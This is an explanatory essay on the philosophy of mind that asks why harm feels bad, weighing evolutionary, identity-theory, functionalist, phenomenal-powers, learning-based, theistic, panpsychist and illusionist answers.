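The match has two parts. Harmful things make animals withdraw, and the states in which animals withdraw feel bad. Selection explains the first part on any theory, because animals that approached harmful things died. Because the dispute is about the second part, the philosopher Joseph Corabi has argued that evolution adds little to James's argument. The match between feeling and behaviour would be just as striking in a creature that an engineer had built.

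James assumed that anyone who accepts that feelings have effects can explain both parts. The two main groups who accept this are interactionists, who think feelings are distinct from brain events but affect them, and identity theorists, who think feelings are brain events. According to Mørch's summary, critics including Robinson and Corabi reply that each view relies on a connection it does not explain.

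| Theory | The connection it has to assume |
|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | Brain processes that drive withdrawal cause unpleasant feelings |
| Interactionism | Unpleasant feelings cause withdrawal |
| Identity theory | Brain processes that drive withdrawal are unpleasant feelings |

An epiphenomenalist who adds the connection in the first row can also explain why burns hurt. Selection favored animals that withdraw from fire, and the process that makes them withdraw also produces pain, by a law of nature. We can ask why that law holds, just as we can ask why the connections in the other two rows hold.

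### Swapping pleasure and pain

Joseph Corabi (2014), in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, claims to refute every argument of James's type. Part of his case is that selection works within the laws of nature and cannot explain them. Genetic differences can change whether a burn causes an animal pain or pleasure, but not what pain makes the animal do if a law of nature fixes that.

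Suppose interactionism is true, and imagine a world where the laws are reversed, so that pleasure makes animals withdraw and pain makes them approach. Both our world and that one start with some animals that feel pain when they are burnt and others that feel pleasure.

| | Burns cause pain | Burns cause pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Our laws: pain drives withdrawal | Withdraws and survives | Stays and dies |
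| Swapped laws: pleasure drives withdrawal | Stays and dies | Withdraws and survives |

Selection works as well in our world, where burns hurt, as in the other, where animals enjoy being burnt but still run away from fire, and find eating painful but still eat. To an outside observer, the surviving animals would look exactly the same in both. So selection explains why burns cause whichever feeling makes animals pull away, but not why that feeling is pain.

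Similarly, crashes cannot explain why a red traffic light means stop in most of the world, because a city where everyone stops at green could be just as safe. If drivers stopped at red in some cities and at green in others, crashes would soon reveal only which cities had signals that didn't suit their drivers.

Many people will find the swapped world absurd because they think pain could not possibly attract anyone just by hurting. Mørch builds a theory on this idea, but it is a claim about the nature of pain that ordinary interactionism does not include.

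The rule for updating odds shows what this does to James's argument:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the match if feelings act) ÷ (chance of the match if they do not)

James in effect takes the chance of the match to be close to 1 if feelings act and small if they don't, so the match strongly favours his view that they act. But if the laws could equally well have been swapped, the chance of the match if feelings act is only 1/2. The chance is also 1/2 for an epiphenomenalist with a single law that ties the process behind withdrawal either to pain or to pleasure. The ratio of the two chances is then 1, and the match doesn't change the odds that feelings act.

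The result changes if epiphenomenalists need more laws than interactionists. If each of Zietsch's thirteen feelings depended on its own law, and each law had an even chance of producing a match, the chance of a complete match would be 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192. An interactionist with a single law would then have an advantage of 4,096 to 1. But either theory could have one law or many. A fair comparison assumes equally simple laws for both, which gives neither theory an advantage.

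Robinson accepts Corabi's point about laws. He has defended epiphenomenalism himself but still calls James's argument "formidable". He thinks epiphenomenalists must answer it by either explaining the match in some other way or giving reasons to doubt that their rivals can explain it. The swapped world is a response of the second kind. It stops James's argument from favouring interactionism, but it leaves the match unexplained.

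### If pain is a brain process

Identity theorists hold that pain is a process in the brain, as water is H₂O, so it has all the effects that the process has. McLaughlin, who holds this view, says that there is then no special problem about how feelings can cause anything. The view also seems to make James's explanation work. On this view, selection favoured animals in which burns set off a certain brain process, because that process, which is pain, made them withdraw.

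One neural process, N₁, drives approach, and another, N₂, drives withdrawal. Researchers would need evidence to learn that N₂ is pain. Robinson therefore argues that, as far as we can tell before seeing that evidence, N₁ might have turned out to be pain and N₂ pleasure, with every nerve cell working as it does now. Selection would have produced the same brain, and people would seek out painful meals and thrive on them. If so, selection does not explain why N₂ is the process that hurts.

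Identity theorists answer that this is not a real possibility. In 1971 the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that if A is B, then A is necessarily B. B is necessarily identical to itself, and whatever is true of B is true of A, since they are the same thing. So if pain is N₂, no creature could have N₂ without pain, just as nobody could meet Samuel Clemens without meeting Mark Twain, because they were the same man.

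McLaughlin adds that identities have no explanation, although we need evidence to accept them. If neuroscientists found that people are in pain exactly when N₂ occurs, the best explanation would be that pain and N₂ are the same. The swap seems possible only because we have two ways of thinking about one process. We know it as pain by feeling it and as N₂ through neuroscience, and we can't derive either idea from the other by reasoning alone.

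Corabi objects that the match was supposed to be evidence, and evidence depends on what we had reason to expect. Mørch supports this with an extreme case. Suppose someone claims that everything that happens is necessary. On this theory, it was certain to rain this morning, but the theory would not have helped anyone predict the rain, so the rain is not evidence for it. An epiphenomenalist could also claim that the laws connecting brain processes to feelings are necessary, and this would help their view just as much.

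Robinson had also argued in 2007 that pain and N₂ are not like the usual examples of identity. Someone who knows how H₂O molecules behave can work out why water flows and freezes, but someone who knew everything about the cells in N₂ would apparently still not see why it hurts. McLaughlin agrees that this gap will remain, but thinks it lies between our concepts and not in the world. His position is consistent, and the swapped case damages it less than it damages interactionism, under which the laws could have been different. But identity theorists then have to learn from observation that N₂ is painful, because they cannot derive it from the theory of natural selection.

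Robinson mentions another swap, which is harder to dismiss because it is compatible with pain being N₂. N₂'s effect on behaviour depends on the cells it connects to. With different connections elsewhere in the brain, N₂ might have driven approach and N₁ withdrawal. Selection would then have favoured animals in which food set off N₂ and burns set off N₁, so food would hurt and burns would be pleasant. Kripke's argument does not rule out this swap, because N₂ is pain in both brains.

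An identity theorist could reply that N₂ includes its connections, so a process that drove approach would be a different process. This is reasonable if pain is a pattern of activity across much of the brain, but less so if it is the firing of one small group of cells. The reply also moves towards functionalism, which Tomasik holds. Some functionalists go further and hold that the word "pain" means a state with a certain role. A state that drew animals towards fire would then not count as pain, and the match would be almost certain. Mørch objects that if "pain" meant this, the match should not puzzle anyone who understood the word. The definition also has the same weakness as Spencer's, because it does not mention that pain hurts.

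## What else could explain why harm feels bad?

Natural selection explains why animals pull away from fire but, on most theories of the mind, not why the state that makes them pull away is painful. Some philosophers reply that the state could not have felt any other way. Others think that each animal learns to find the state bad, or that there is a purpose behind the laws connecting brains with feelings. A few deny that there is any such feeling.

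### A state that pushes us away

Functionalists who define pain by its role say that a state which drew animals towards fire would not be pain. This definition is too strict as it stands, because people occasionally have pains they don't try to escape.

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis dealt with such cases by imagining a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to get rid of it. Lewis said the man is still in pain, because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most people. A functionalist could say the same about patients with pain asymbolia. The definition would then allow individual exceptions but still rule out a whole species that is attracted to pain.

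If this seems to define the puzzle away, we can restate it without the word "pain". Why does a burn feel like *this*, and not like sugar on the tongue? Functionalists reply that once we have described everything the state does, including how it holds attention and disrupts other plans, there is no further feeling to explain. Turzynski (2017), in *The Evolutionary Function of Consciousness and Fregean Representationalism*, attributes the puzzle to an "intuition of contingency", the impression that feeling and function could each have existed without the other.

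In *Psychophysical Harmony* (2023), Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett imagine a mind without a body whose experience exactly matches that of someone under torture. They find it self-evident that the experience would be bad. If they are right, its badness can't depend on links with behaviour. A functionalist can reply that we picture this mind by picturing ourselves desperate to escape, and that nothing bad would be left without the desperation. But the two sides disagree about that last claim, so functionalism answers the question only for people who already accept that a feeling is nothing more than its role.

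### An order from the body

Colin Klein, who thinks that people with asymbolia have stopped caring about their bodies, has a more specific account of the role. In *What the Body Commands* (2015), he argues that pain is a command to protect a part of the body. On his account, the pain of a sprained ankle is a command to keep weight off the ankle, not a description of it, and a stronger pain is a command with higher priority.

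The idea that pain is an order fits lasting pain, which provides little new information but keeps people off an injured ankle for as long as it needs rest. It also fits pain without injury. An order can't be true or false, so on this view pain in a healthy back is an unjustified order rather than a false report of damage.

But commands do not usually hurt. Klein treats itches and thirst as commands too, and neither is normally as bad as a burn. Critics also point out that a command to protect an ankle gives no reason to take a painkiller, which stops the command without helping the ankle. Klein responds by separating pain from the suffering it usually causes. People take the painkiller because they are suffering, and the suffering needs its own explanation. His theory may therefore be right about what pain is for without explaining why it is unpleasant.

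### Maya steps on a nail

Mørch thinks that pain makes creatures try to avoid it because of how it feels, not because a separate law of nature connects the feeling with avoidance. She calls this the phenomenal powers view. To support it, she imagines a girl named Maya who was born unable to feel pain and grew up in isolation. Maya knows that pain is an experience that goes with certain states of the body, but she doesn't know that people avoid it. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail and feels pain for the first time.

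Mørch argues that Maya would know at once that this feeling will always make anyone who has it try to avoid it, unless they have some other motive. She would not need to step on more nails or watch other people do so. The effects of other causes can't be known this way. For example, someone lifting a heavy object for the first time could not tell from its feel how fast it would fall.

If Mørch is right, no creature could be attracted to pain by the way it feels, which rules out the world Corabi describes, where pleasure makes creatures withdraw and pain makes them approach. Selection can then explain why harmful things came to hurt and beneficial things came to feel good, as Spencer and James thought. The same principle covers both pain and pleasure, and anyone who has felt them can see why they have the effects they do.

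Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, objects that readers of this story may be recoiling from the thought of a pierced foot rather than from the sensation. Even without the nail, they could not imagine Maya's first pain without drawing on a lifetime of experience in which pain and injury went together. Mørch anticipated this objection, arguing that other strong associations do not stop us from imagining one thing without the other. For example, people expect an object to move only when something touches it, but they can still imagine one object moving another from a distance.

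One real case is somewhat like Maya's. In 2015 John Wood and colleagues at University College London gave an opioid-blocking drug to a 39-year-old woman who had been born without working Nav1.7 channels. She then felt pain for the first time, from a hot laser, and Wood told *New Scientist* that she seemed to have rather enjoyed it. Mørch's story leads us to expect otherwise, but the pain was brief and harmless, and the woman already knew what pain was. She may have enjoyed the novelty despite the pain.

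Zietsch gives a further counterexample from his own experience. He often bites the inside of his cheek hard enough to hurt, and he likes the sensation until just before the bite would damage the tissue. Mørch holds that people who seek pain want a pleasure that comes with it, but Zietsch can find no second sensation. She could also reply that a sensation he likes isn't pain in her sense, because she uses the word only for sensations that have their usual unpleasant side. But as Zietsch says, her view would then risk being true by definition and explaining nothing. Mørch tries to avoid this by identifying pain by how it feels rather than by what it does. The dispute then depends on whether a gentle bite and a hard one feel the same to Zietsch except in strength, which only he can judge.

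He also asks what pain is supposed to make people do. No single action follows from pain in every case. Someone with a headache might take a pill, drink water or think about something else, and someone with a scalded hand might turn off the tap. But Mørch's view requires only that the person tries to avoid the pain in some way. A blog post, *There is a conceptual connection between pain and avoidance intentionality* (2026), uses the same distinction to answer an example of Cutter's, in which a sleeper has a painful dream but lies still. Within the dream, the sleeper tries to run away or wake up.

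This reply raises a new difficulty, because selection acts on movements, not attempts. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is hard to imagine pain without an urge to escape, but they find it easy to imagine pain having strange physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. If the laws of nature made every attempt to stay move the body away, and every attempt to leave keep it in place, animals that enjoyed fire would try to stay in it but move away and survive. Mørch ruled out swapping which feelings go with which attempts, but that doesn't rule out swapping which attempts go with which movements. She assumes as background that attempts mostly succeed, and points out that no rival theory explains this either.

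Zietsch's last objection is that different parts of the brain produce the sensation of pain and the attempt to escape it, so a skilled enough surgeon could in principle connect the sensation to some other action. Mørch told him that this is impossible. She might say that the surgery would change how the sensation felt, or would add a second cause that overpowered the sensation. But her reasons come from introspection, and Philip Goff doubts that introspection shows that our experiences are essentially causes.

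Her view also has to fit with physics, which seems to leave no causal role for feelings. She suggests combining it with Russellian monism. According to this theory, physics describes only what matter does, and matter's inner nature is experience or something closely related to it. Feelings would then act through ordinary physical forces instead of adding to them. But this requires accepting that something like experience exists throughout nature, and nobody has explained how the tiny experiences of particles could combine into the pain of a burnt hand.

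### A neutral sensation that turns bad

Zietsch's own theory does not give feelings any power to push. It has four steps:

1. Selection builds animals that detect certain dangers, such as a cut or a burn, and avoid them without having to learn.
2. Some of the brain activity involved comes with a sensation. In itself the sensation is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and it might differ from one individual to another.
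3. The sensation keeps occurring together with the danger, so the animal learns to treat the sensation as bad too. In the same way, an animal learns to avoid a red light that comes before an electric shock.
4. Treating the sensation as bad is an unconscious process, but it changes the whole experience, much as recognising a face changes what it is like to see it. When we call a sensation unpleasant, we mean that we treat it as bad in this way.

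On this account, burns feel bad because everyone learns to dislike whatever burns feel like. Natural selection did not have to favour painful sensations over pleasant ones, so the puzzle about swapped laws does not arise. The theory also explains why some sensations are neutral or mixed. Green is neutral because it has no regular connection with harm or benefit. A fluttering stomach is mixed because it can come before a speech or a date, and people may dislike it in one case and enjoy it in the other.

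Zietsch argues that a pain can be more or less bad while the sensation stays the same, and suggests pressing a fingernail into your palm until it hurts slightly. Most people do not mind this much, but they would find the same sensation horrible if it appeared in an eyeball for no reason. They would also be frightened, however, so the example may show only that fear makes an experience worse.

### What newborns can tell us

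Newborn babies seem to dislike some things without having learned to. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put sweet and bitter drops on the tongues of babies who had not yet had their first feed. The babies relaxed and sucked at the sweet drops, and gaped or grimaced at the bitter ones. Babies also cry and screw up their faces when a nurse pricks a heel to take blood. In 2015 Sezgi Goksan, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues scanned ten babies less than a week old while poking their feet, and found activity in 18 of the 20 brain regions that responded in adults.

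Zietsch's theory requires the sensation of bitterness to occur together with an inborn response to bitter substances. It does not require newborns to have learned from experience that bitter plants are poisonous, which none have. Zietsch notes that learning from such pairings begins before birth, and it can also be fast. In 2002 Anna Taddio and colleagues studied newborns who needed repeated heel pricks in their first day or so because their mothers had diabetes. When a nurse later cleaned their skin before taking blood, these babies grimaced more than others did, apparently because they had learned what came next.

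A grimace doesn't show what a baby feels, either. Steiner saw the same expressions in babies born without most of the brain above the brainstem. Zietsch's theory implies that a baby's first bitter taste could feel neutral even as the baby grimaces, and a baby can't tell us whether it does. The heel prick is harder for the theory to explain, because a baby in the womb has had little chance to connect that sort of sensation with injury. If the first prick already hurts, either the sensation came to feel bad after being paired with injury just once, or it felt bad without any learning.

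Ronald Melzack and T. H. Scott came closer to a test in 1957. They raised Scottish terriers in cages that kept them from most everyday knocks and scrapes. As adults, many of the dogs put their noses into the flame of a lighted match, some more than once. They also hardly reacted to pinpricks. This is what we would expect if dogs have to learn that pain is bad. But these dogs had missed almost every other kind of experience too, and they were wildly excitable. They may have felt ordinary pain without working out that it came from the match.

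If badness is learned, something must mark injury as bad before the learning starts. Zietsch answers that natural selection does this. Even honeybees avoid certain harmful things by instinct and then learn to avoid whatever accompanies them. He adds that an animal guided by pain would need the same inborn information, because its body would have to produce pain in response to the right events.

That explains the behaviour well, but it makes the fourth step harder to understand. The theory starts with a neutral sensation and an unconscious process and ends with agony, so it has to explain why treating a sensation as bad should make it feel awful and not delightful. Cutter and Crummett raise this problem for any theory that says pain is bad because we dislike it. If the dislike is itself a feeling, the theory must explain why that feeling goes with avoidance. If the dislike is only a tendency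 to behave in a certain way, it is hard to see how it could make torture so terrible. Zietsch treats the dislike as a tendency of this kind, which brings him close to the functionalists.

### No function of its own

In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (2015), Zack Robinson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini consider the possibility that consciousness has no function. Biologists usually explain where a trait came from by looking for its function. Philosophers have suggested that consciousness helps with reasoning or learning, but both seem possible without it. Consciousness could instead be a by-product of other traits, or an accident that spread by chance, and evolution would still explain why we have it.

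Failing to find a function is only weak evidence that there isn't one, and the question about learning is less settled than the argument assumes. A larger problem is that the proposal doesn't explain why pain feels bad. If consciousness is an accident, it is also an accident that feelings match fitness. If consciousness is a by-product, some rule must make the brain processes that drive withdrawal produce bad feelings and not good ones. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini could fairly reply that they set out to explain why consciousness exists, not why it has the qualities it does. But then their proposal needs one of the other accounts to explain those qualities.

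### Was the match intended?

Cutter and Crummett think God is the best explanation for why harm feels bad. They start from a point also made in Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, that an evolutionary explanation of our feelings assumes pleasure and pain are not the wrong way round, just as it assumes life can copy itself.

They call the match "psychophysical harmony" and extend it well beyond pain. Another example is that people's descriptions of their experiences are mostly true. Suppose a machine prints "LOUD" just before it makes a loud noise and "RISING" just before a rising one. A shared mechanism would explain why each word goes with a particular sound, but not why the words are true of the sounds. Similarly, saying that one brain process causes both a pain and the words "this is bad" doesn't explain why the words are true of the pain.

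Cutter and Crummett argue that most possible laws would have produced a mismatch, and that the simplest might have given every brain the same buzzing noise. A good God would have a reason to choose laws under which creatures' feelings make sense of their actions. As an illustration, they suppose that someone begins by thinking God's existence a tenth as probable as its opposite, and that harmony is 50 times more likely if God exists. The new odds are

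1/10 × 50 = 5

or five to one in favour. They consider 50 a very cautious figure, but nobody has a way to measure it.

Evidence against God can be weighed in the same way. Suppose that the person had not yet considered useless agony, such as cluster headaches, and that so much of it is 20 times less likely if a good God exists. Counting it lowers the odds that such a God exists to 5/20, or one to four. Cutter and Crummett accept that suffering may count against God, but think that harmony could outweigh it. They add that their argument would equally support a creator who was less than perfectly good or powerful, or a universe with a purpose and no creator, so it does not single out the God of any religion.

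Adam Pautz, who takes the puzzle seriously, asks why the abundance of cheese isn't an equally good reason to believe in a God who loves cheese. Cutter and Crummett reply that a God who knew everything would know what was worth creating and so have a motive to create it, whereas a special love of cheese would be an arbitrary addition. This makes their God less arbitrary than one who loves cheese, but it does not show how probable such a God was to begin with.

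The world may also be less harmonious than the argument assumes. For example, some people crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Useless pains are not good examples, because harmony requires only that people try to escape pain, and someone with a cluster headache does try desperately. The same puzzle also arises for God, whose own experiences would presumably have to fit God's choices. If a believer answers that they fit by nature, Mørch can say the same about pain and the effort to escape it.

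Identity theorists reply instead that if pain is a certain brain process, not even God could have paired it with a different one. Cutter and Crummett answer with a story about a visitor to an island who doubts that people can move boulders, then finds the boulders there arranged in a neat circle. The visitor should conclude that people have been there and can move boulders. Similarly, they say, harmony should make us doubt that the link between brain and feeling was beyond anyone's control. This argument will not persuade people who think that identities never need explaining, or who give God's existence a much lower probability than the visitor gave to people having been on the island.

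Recent replies have mostly concerned the form of the argument. Békefi (2025) responds in *Bernáth's Theistic Arguments* to a version from László Bernáth's book on free will, and argues that it works just as well without free will. Safizadeh and Mohammadi-Rezaei (2026) want to turn the probabilistic argument into a certain proof. They rely on the principle that a cause must be of the same kind as its effect, which would mean that nothing unconscious could produce conscious harmony. But people who think that brains evolved from unconscious matter reject that principle, so the probabilistic version has a better chance of persuading them.

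### A universe that responds to value

Goff looks for a purpose without a traditional God. In 2018 he listed three possible explanations for the way thoughts fit with actions: God, laws of nature that favour what is valuable, and a basic ability of conscious beings to respond to reasons. In *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023) he develops the third into "pan-agentialism", the view that even particles have simple experiences and respond to them rationally. On this view, a particle's experience is so crude that it only ever has one option, which is why physicists can describe its behaviour with fixed equations. Animals have richer experiences and more options, and they avoid pain because it gives them a reason to do so.

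Physicists have so far not needed to assume such a tendency. If it makes a difference in animals, brains should sometimes behave in ways that the physics of their particles does not predict, and nobody has observed this. If it has no effect, it is hard to see what evidence could support it. Goff can reply that brains are far too complicated for anyone to have checked, but that would only mean the idea hasn't been ruled out, which isn't yet a reason to believe it.

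*Harmony in a panpsychist world* (Saad, 2022) also supposes that experience exists throughout nature, but uses the idea to make harmony less surprising rather than to explain it. A monkey that typed a sonnet would surprise us less if we knew that countless monkeys had been typing nonsense. Likewise, if most things in the universe have experiences that do not fit what they do, we should expect a few whose experiences do fit.

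Cutter and Crummett argue that even if there are many universes, each with different laws, it would still be surprising that we live in one of the few where harm feels bad. Many universes can help to explain why we find ourselves in one that allows life, because nobody could live in the others to notice. But creatures that enjoyed injuries and fled from them anyway would also be alive to notice how injuries felt.

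### Is the hurt an illusion?

The philosopher Keith Frankish rejects the assumption, shared by nearly all these theories, that experiences have private inner qualities. In a 2016 article he defended illusionism, the view that they only seem to. On this view, the brain monitors its own activity and represents it in a simplified and misleading way, so we come to believe that experiences have a feel beyond everything the brain does.

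On this view, a person with a burnt hand really does have the damage signals, the distress, the inability to think about anything else and the wish for it to stop. The illusion is an extra quality of hurting, which supposedly could have been pleasant while all the rest stayed the same. If there is no such quality, no one has to explain how it came to match behaviour. Natural selection would explain the distress in the usual way, and perhaps the illusion too, since an animal whose brain represented an injury as unquestionably terrible would be unlikely to neglect it.

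Frankish draws on the same facts as Huxley. If brain processes fully explain why people say and believe that pain has an indescribable awfulness, people would say and believe this whether or not it was true. Frankish concludes that the belief is false, while Cutter and Crummett think it is true by remarkable luck and take that luck as evidence of design.

Illusionism is hardest to accept in the case of pain. A traveller can seem to see water in a desert where there is none, but if a hand seems to hurt, it hurts. Illusionists reply that "seems" means only that the brain represents the hand's state as having a certain quality, which does not require a real feeling as well. Many philosophers find that this reply leaves out the feeling itself, which was the one thing they were sure of. François Kammerer raised a moral difficulty in 2019. People think torture is wrong mainly because of how it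 feels, so illusionists have to explain what is wrong with it if nothing feels that way. They can point to the victim's distress and frustrated desire for it to end, both of which they accept as real, but they then have to explain why these states matter so much without appealing to how the states feel.

Illusionists must also explain how the brain produces the illusion. Researchers could investigate this by looking for the process that leads people to judge that a burn is unbearable and that words cannot describe it. But finding that process would not show that the hurt is an illusion. People make these judgements with their brains, so every other theory also allows for such a process.
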